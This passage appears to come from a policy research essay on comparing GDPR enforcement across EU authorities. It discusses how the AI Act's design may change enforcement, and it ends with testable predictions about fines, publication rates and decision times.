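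One useful way to compare authorities is to follow the same company across borders. Amazon's systems for managing warehouse workers led to proceedings in France and Germany. The French authority ruled against the company in December 2023. The authority in the German state of Lower Saxony had ruled against it three years earlier, but a court in Hanover overturned that decision. A researcher who counted only the authorities' decisions would miss this difference in outcome.

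The experts also noticed that courts often settle disputes over workers' data under national labour law and hardly mention the GDPR. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung adds that the GDPR plays a larger part where labour protection is weaker, for example for delivery riders whom platforms treat as self-employed. A country with few GDPR cases about work may therefore protect its workers well under labour law. In a regression on case numbers, that country would look like a weak enforcer.

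The method's weakness is that a different expert describes each country. According to Gaudio's list of contributors, most are academics, but the Dutch expert is a practising lawyer and the Irish one is Johnny Ryan, who wrote ICCL's critical report on the authorities. Ireland may look worse partly because a campaigner described it. Researchers can check for this by giving all the experts the same invented case, such as an employer that ranks warehouse staff by software, and asking what the local authority would do and how long it would take. Asking a second expert in two or three of the countries would show how much the answers depend on the person.

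### What changes under the AI Act

Some findings about data protection depend on features of the GDPR that the AI Act lacks.

| Feature of the AI Act | What it changes | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before sale | Providers must assess high-risk systems before selling them, and outside bodies certify some | A company may repair or abandon a faulty system before any authority hears of it, so few cases could mean that the rules work |
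| Several authorities per country | Banks, medical devices and hiring software can fall under different bodies | Cases will be scattered over many websites, and a national total requires all of them |
| Central enforcement for general-purpose models | The Commission decides, not 27 countries | Researchers can compare companies and years but not countries |
| Weaker complaint route | Authorities have to find more breaches themselves | The record will depend more on inspection plans and less on what people notice |
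| Decisions about products | An authority can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system | Coded decisions will say more about design and documents, and less about what happened to a particular person |

Having several authorities per country would give researchers a larger sample, but the effective sample would be smaller than the number of authorities, because bodies in the same country share a government and often a budget process. Researchers could also make a new comparison, between authorities within one country. If Ireland's 15 or so authorities apply the same Act, differences between them cannot come from national legal culture.

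Checks before sale are the hardest part of AI law for researchers to study. Under the GDPR, an authority's file on a deletion request shows that something went wrong for somebody. But if a provider fixes a hiring tool during its own assessment, the only record is an internal document, which the law keeps confidential even if an authority obtains it. Researchers could ask certification bodies how many systems they rejected or sent back, but for most high-risk uses, providers assess their own systems.

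### Will enforcement be just as uneven?

In *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou (2025), then a law student at Stanford, expects many of the GDPR's problems to return under the AI Act because the two laws have a similar structure. National bodies with different budgets, procedures and priorities will interpret the same text. Their expertise will vary, since Spain planned one main authority, while Finland proposed to use ten existing ones, including its energy and medicines agencies. The Act also does not require authorities to publish their decisions.

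Authorities can interpret the GDPR very differently. To calculate fines based on turnover, the Irish authority used Twitter's annual report, while the Norwegian authority relied on online articles about the dating app Grindr's revenue. The European Data Protection Board later issued detailed guidelines on fines, but no such guidelines existed for the AI Act when Zhou wrote.

Such differences show no sign of disappearing with time under the GDPR. Zhou reports that Germany, Spain and Italy imposed just over half of the 2,208 fines up to May 2021. In the EDPB's table for 2025, Slovakia, Germany and Spain imposed 63% of the fines.

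Zhou also gives two reasons for optimism. The first is that central enforcement for general-purpose models leaves national authorities no room to disagree. This is correct, but it also makes enforcement for those models depend on a single, thinly staffed office. The second is that the Act's focus on high-risk systems lets national authorities ignore trivial breaches. This is plausible because data protection authorities spend so much of their time on complaints, every one of which they must handle. However, many of the new authorities have other duties and may work on AI only in the time those duties leave.

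A third reason is that the Act has no lead authority, which Zhou treats as a drawback. Much of the imbalance in GDPR fines came from the one-stop-shop. Under the AI Act, any national authority can act against a system sold in its country. If it restricts a system and neither the Commission nor another country objects within three months, the other countries must normally restrict it too. One strict authority could therefore raise standards across the EU, which was much harder under the GDPR.

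Zhou is probably right about hiring, credit and other high-risk uses, because the differences in expertise, funding and publication remain. States have also been uneven in naming their authorities. The GDPR record is much less informative about general-purpose models.

### Should data protection authorities do the job?

In July 2024 the EDPB recommended that countries make their data protection authorities responsible for many high-risk systems. The board was recommending its own members, but the case has some merit. The authorities are independent of government, and Mazur and colleagues found that most had already handled cases about automated decisions. A CV-sorting tool also processes personal data, so if a separate body regulated AI, an employer using the tool could face two investigations with conflicting results. For certain sensitive uses, such as policing and border control, the Act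 already requires a data protection authority or a body with comparable independence.

One argument against having data protection authorities enforce AI rules is that they lack capacity. Only five of the 18 authorities in Sivan-Sevilla's study had more than six technical experts, and the other 13 had five or fewer. Those numbers are from around 2020 and have probably risen, but officials interviewed in 2022 and 2023 still described shortages. New complaints about AI would compete for staff time with thousands about unanswered letters and marketing emails. Data protection authorities also have little experience of testing products, which matters for an AI system in a lift or a medical scanner. Machinery and medical device regulators test products routinely, though few of them have had to judge whether a tool discriminates.

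Some governments have already chosen a body other than the data protection authority to supervise hiring tools, so researchers could compare those countries with ones where the data protection authority does it. But a country with a strong data protection authority was probably more likely to give it the job, so a fair comparison would match countries on how active that authority was before the AI Act.

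### Predictions that researchers can check

| Prediction | Data | Result that would count against it | Earliest useful date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three countries will impose most of the fines | Annual national reports to the Commission | The top three impose less than 47%, which is the three largest countries' share of the EU's population | 2029, with figures for 2028 |
| Countries will publish very different shares of their decisions | The same reports, compared with authorities' websites | Similar shares in most countries | 2028, with figures for 2027 |
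| Authorities with more technical staff will investigate more | The reports on money and staff that states owe the Commission every two years, and case logs | No relationship after allowing for population | 2029 |
| The Commission will decide cases faster than data protection authorities did | Dates of its first requests and decisions | No decision on the first requests by early 2032 | Any time before then |
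| Data protection authorities will act on hiring and credit tools sooner than other bodies | ADAPT's list of authorities and the first orders or fines | No difference between matched countries | End of 2029 |

The 2032 date is based on one of the GDPR's slow cases. Ireland opened an inquiry into Meta in April 2019 and reached a final decision in September 2024, nearly five and a half years later. The same interval counted from August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests, ends in early 2032. An information request comes before a full inquiry, so this is a generous limit, and a decision in 2028 would be much faster.

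Researchers can test the first prediction only with a reasonable number of fines. If 27 equally active countries imposed only ten fines between them, the three countries with the most fines would usually account for four to six of them by chance alone. Researchers should also count orders and withdrawals separately, since a country that removes unsafe systems from the market without fining anyone would otherwise appear inactive.

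The Commission might not publish every national report in full, so researchers who want the 2028 figures may have to request them in 2029.
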